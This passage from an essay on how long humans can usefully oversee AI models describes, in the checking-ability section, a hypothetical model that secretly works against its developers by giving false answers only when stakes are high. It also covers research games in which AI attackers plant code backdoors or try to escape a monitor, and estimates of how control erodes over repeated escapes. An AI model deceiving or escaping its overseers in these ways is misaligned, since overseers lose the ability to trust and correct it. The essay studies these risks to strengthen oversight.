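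The speed at which AI catches up with people on benchmarks can also be a poor guide to how long human advantages will last, because researchers don't choose benchmark tasks at random. ARC Prize designs its tests to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that learns as efficiently as people, and it is already planning the next ones. These tests start with a human lead because their designers looked for one. Once a test is well known, developers have a reason to train on similar tasks. The human lead in an ability that nobody tests or trains for might therefore last longer than the benchmarks suggest, or it might already have disappeared without anyone noticing.

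Much of what overseers do has no clear score, so developers can't train models for it as directly as for tasks that have one. Models could therefore take longer to match people at this work, but abilities they learn on scored tasks may carry over to it.

Past speed is also an unreliable guide because it keeps changing. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on an index that combines many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before.

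*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a sharper change in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity for OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The new rate may not last, since the fast period is still less than a year long, and it may not apply equally to other abilities, since OpenAI measured perplexity on its own code. Even so, a forecast based on the 2022–2025 trend would have badly underestimated the improvement in perplexity in 2026.

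The human lead in visual perception could last a few months or several years, and the July scores aren't enough to tell which. A developer whose oversight plan depends on that lead would be safer assuming it will last only months.

When people no longer lead on any available test, the tests also stop showing how far ahead the models are. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, points out that companies justify releasing models partly by establishing upper limits on what the models can do. It suggests testing models on problems nobody has solved. This might show how far models have surpassed people, but it wouldn't help find tasks where people still lead, because people haven't solved these problems either.

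### Complementarity

People can add something without a lead as long as they are right on some of the model's errors. The earlier definition of opportunity can be written as

opportunity = (1 − model accuracy) × people's accuracy on the model's errors

In the study by Shi and colleagues, the model was right 65.3% of the time, and people were right in 36.7% of the cases it got wrong. The table shows what would happen if the model improved while people's accuracy stayed at 36.7% on the model's errors and 62.5% overall. Only the first row comes from real data.

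| Model accuracy | Opportunity: only people right | Risk: only the model right | When only one is right, how often it is people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65.3% | 12.7% | 15.5% | 45% |
| 75% | 9.2% | 21.7% | 30% |
| 85% | 5.5% | 28.0% | 16% |
| 95% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 5% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 36.9% | 1% |

The opportunity shrinks and becomes harder to use. When the model is right in 65.3% of the cases where an overseer must choose between it and a person, the choice is fairly even. At 95%, a routing rule has to be very good at finding the one case in 20 where the model is wrong.

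The 36.7% will probably change too, but we can't predict the direction from one model. It will fall if developers first remove the errors that people can see. If it fell to 20%, a model with 95% accuracy would leave an opportunity of only 1.0%. But if the model learns to solve harder problems while still misreading simple mazes, people might catch 80% of its remaining errors, and the opportunity would be 4.0%.

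*Human-AI Complementarity* calls complementarity a "moving target" because the most useful kind of assistance changed as raters gained practice. In that study, routing sentences to people when the AI checker had low confidence helped because people were more accurate on those sentences. It would stop helping if a new checker matched their accuracy there, even if the checker still made many mistakes.

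An opportunity of 1.8% may still be worth having, because an average counts every error equally, even though some errors cost far more than others. Suppose a company always follows the human reviewer when the reviewer and the model disagree. If the model is 95% accurate, this corrects 1.8% of decisions but turns 34.3% from right to wrong. The policy still saves money if each corrected error would have cost more than about 19 times as much as each new one. Stopping a harmless payment for an hour might cost $20, while letting a large fraud through might cost $100,000. A human veto would make sense for such payments, but would waste time on decisions about spelling.

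The remaining errors could also be the most dangerous ones. A model secretly working against its developers could have excellent average accuracy and give false answers only when a lot depended on them. Human reviewers would be valuable if they could spot those answers, but nothing in the present data shows that they could.

Reviewers may stop paying attention while they still have chances to correct the model. When the model is 65.3% accurate, a reviewer has a chance to correct it about once in eight items. At 95% accuracy, that falls to once in 54, and at 99% to once in 272. Voudouris and colleagues identify limited attention as one bottleneck, and a reviewer who has agreed with the model 200 times in a row is unlikely to read the next item carefully. As models improve, it will probably make more sense to send people the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm, whatever the model's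 confidence.

### Checking ability

Checking can survive the loss of a lead, since people don't have to produce the answer. But the system they are checking may also get better at hiding its mistakes. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied this contest using Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer's rating is lower than its opponent's by some gap, its chance of winning is

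P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

With no gap the chance is 50%. It falls to 24% at 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight. They rated each model separately in the two roles and compared these ratings with its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. From the fitted trends, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points above the overseer's.

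| Game | The overseer's job | Who gained from greater general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the killer among them | Both sides, the villagers more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the side with the right answer | The judge, hardly the debaters | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a fault planted in a program | Both sides, the attacker more | 10.0% |
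| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | The monitor, hardly the AI | 9.4% |

These results are less encouraging than the range of 9% to 52% might suggest. At a 400-point gap, the plain Elo formula gives the weaker side a 9% chance of winning. Two of the games are almost exactly at that level, and Mafia is only a little higher. Debate accounts for the 52%, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time.

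The relation between general ability and skill at a game also has limits. Below some general rating g₁, a model can't play at all, and above a higher rating g₂, getting smarter no longer helps. Between the two, Engels and colleagues assume a straight line:

rating in the game = lowest rating + α × (general rating − g₁)

The slope α measures how much a player's performance in a game improves with each point of general ability. One test used a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. Weak models play badly. But once a model learns to land on 1, 6, 11 or 16 whenever it can, no opponent can beat it from any of those counts, however capable the opponent is.

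The same could be true of some checks on AI systems. In the debate about prime numbers, the judge finished by dividing 95 by 5, which showed that 95 isn't prime. A debater far more capable than Alice couldn't have changed that result. People's ability to check should last longest where a dispute ends in a fact they can verify themselves, provided the stronger system can't steer the dispute away from it.

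#### Overseeing in steps

The estimates in the table allow for nested oversight, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Whether nesting helps depends mainly on the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage in the game over an opponent of equal general ability. The examples below use the formula from Engels and colleagues, with invented ratings and a slope of 1 for both sides.

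| General gap | Overseer's head start | Success in one step | Success with the best number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points | None | 9% | 9% (one step) |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 2,000 points | 1,200 points | 1% | 97% (about twelve steps) |

With no head start, splitting the gap in two lowers the overseer's chance of success, because the overseer has to win twice at 24%, which happens 6% of the time. With a large head start, each small step is nearly safe and the overseer can cover a very large gap. Designers of oversight schemes would therefore gain more from finding tasks that favour the overseer than from adding steps to a task that doesn't. The last row also assumes the steps are independent. If one hidden flaw passes from each model to the next, twelve steps could fail together.

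#### What this means for human overseers

All the overseers in these games were models, so the results don't measure people. The attackers were also playing a role, and their backdoors were often obvious to humans. Smarter attackers were better at making backdoors that worked but not at hiding them, and real attacks could be much subtler.

The slopes still suggest how an unaided person would fare as models improve. Model overseers can improve with each release, but the person stays much the same, so the important slope is the opponent's. In Debate and Wargames, opponents hardly gained from greater general ability, so a fixed overseer would keep roughly the same chance of success, whether that chance is high or low. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, a fixed overseer would fall further behind with every new model.

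Engels and colleagues also show how quickly small risks add up. If each new model has the same chance p of escaping oversight, and one escape is permanent, then the chance of still being in control falls to half after

ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

models. Suppose a company trains a new model every two months. If p is 1%, the chance reaches half after 69 models, or more than 11 years. If p is 10%, it takes about 13 months. Nobody knows the real value of p, and these games are too simple to provide it, but a check that works nine times in ten would clearly not be enough on its own.

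### Authority

People's authority doesn't depend on beating a model at anything, so better predictions alone can't end it.

One objection is that a system that reasons better about medicine may also reason better about ethics. If so, perhaps people should listen to its arguments and change their minds. If they are still persuaded after careful thought, their considered judgement has changed, and oversight should follow the new one. If they aren't persuaded and the system acts on its own conclusion anyway, it is no longer aiming to do what people want. Someone who believes that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants might accept that, but they would be rejecting the usual definition of alignment, under which people still have a role.

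A more practical objection is that a model may predict people's considered views better than their own quick ratings do. Suppose a hospital asks patients to rate a proposed treatment plan in 20 seconds, then asks some of them to spend an hour discussing it with a doctor and their family. If the quick rating matches the patient's later view 70% of the time and a model's prediction matches it 90%, the prediction is better evidence of what the patient wants.

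The hospital can learn this only if some patients do the hour of thinking. With 100 patients, the 90% figure would have a margin of error of about six points either way, which is precise enough to distinguish it from 70%. People would therefore give far fewer judgements, but each would matter more. They would also have to reach their view before seeing the prediction, because seeing it can easily lead them to agree with it, as happened with the raters who adopted Sonnet's wrong suggestions.

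Even a perfect prediction of what people want would leave some decisions to people. A surgeon who knows that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. Asking lets the patient change their mind, and it makes the decision theirs. Predictions also don't settle disagreements. If a model predicted exactly what each resident of a city thought about a new airport, someone would still have to decide how to weigh the people who want to travel against those who would live with the noise.

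People might nevertheless stop using their authority. A city council that lets a model plan bus routes keeps its authority as long as councillors can recognise a bad result and change the plan. After ten years of accepting every proposal, they may no longer have views of their own about buses. The model would then mostly be predicting expectations that its own earlier plans had created. This could happen without anyone making an obvious mistake, because deferring to a good adviser is often sensible.

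No capability threshold marks the end of human authority, and that end can't be dated like a benchmark result. People could lose authority by getting into the habit of deferring to a system, or because the system no longer responds to their decisions, even while they can still say what they want.

### Proposals to buy time

Developers could also make human contributions last longer by limiting or slowing the models. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* cites human empowerment and control as reasons both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

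Under the OpenAI proposal described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. The first limit would depend directly on whether people could still monitor what models do. But the proposal doesn't specify where this limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

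OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts data, as the shared measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the various methods of building AI mostly draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If that is right, perplexity measures the ability that a model's other abilities come from, without relying on a set of tests that developers can train for one by one.

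Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. So a company might stay within a limit on perplexity and still make its models more capable through extra reinforcement learning.

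A model can also do much better with no further training. On ARC-AGI-3, better memory raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37 points without any change to the model, so its perplexity would have been the same before and after. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, scores on a broad index of capabilities still rose about 52% as fast as the best scores overall (uncertainty range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies' models, a strict limit would at most halve the speed of progress, and a human lead that would otherwise have lasted a year might last two. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate holds for those models, particularly if companies responded to a limit by putting all their effort into other methods.

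Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment work, and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies need to slow down enough to steer safely, but he opposes stopping AI development altogether, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

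A six-week pause in pretraining delays dangerous abilities by less than six weeks, because other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. The estimates include a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei proposes a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

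| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

For the six-week pretraining delay, the model gives only two to three days before dangerous capabilities arrive, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All these figures are very uncertain. Lifland thinks much more time is needed and would prefer an immediate pause in AI research and development while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown.

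Two months might be enough to run one careful study of human judges against a new model, but two or three days would not. Extra time helps only if someone uses it to improve oversight, so moving 100 people to safety work may matter more for human overseers than the delay itself.

### Measurements that would give a warning

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to have independent evaluators inside the company monitor such figures. To find out what people still contribute, developers would also need to test people and models separately and together each time the model or its harness changes.

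Where people's advantage is a lead over the model, the most useful figure is the model's performance as a fraction of people's on new, unpublished tasks, because it can show when to start preparing a replacement. Suppose this fraction doubles every three months, the rate at which models have improved at choosing AI experiments in Jaffe and Sherburn's study. A company that needs six months to redesign its oversight should then start when the model is only a quarter as good as people, because the model will match them six months later.

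For complementarity, developers should track how often people are right on the model's errors, and how many of those corrections a second model could have made. This gets harder as models improve. To measure a rate of around 37% to within five points, researchers need about 360 errors. A model with 65.3% accuracy makes that many in about 1,000 questions, but one with 95% accuracy takes more than 7,000. If only a small share of the errors are important, random questions will rarely include them, and researchers will have to build difficult cases on purpose.

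To track how well people can check AI work, developers need tests in which each new model plants flaws and the same group of reviewers looks for them. If reviewers catch 80% of the flaws from one model, 70% from the next and 60% from the one after, the trend is a warning even though they still catch most flaws. The tests should also include sound work, because reviewers who rejected everything would catch every flaw. Developers should report separate results for disputes that can be settled by looking up a fact and disputes that depend on a judgement about relevance or risk. Reviewers will probably start to fail on the second kind sooner, and a good average could hide this.

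For authority, a developer could ask people to think through a sample of decisions before they see what the model predicts, then check whether the system acts on their answers. It could also count how often people overrule the model in ordinary use. A fall in that number could mean the model has learned what people want, or people have stopped thinking about it. To tell the difference, the developer could occasionally show people predictions it knows are wrong, where doing so can't cause harm. If people accept the wrong predictions as readily as the right ones, they are no longer exercising the judgement that the system is supposed to track.
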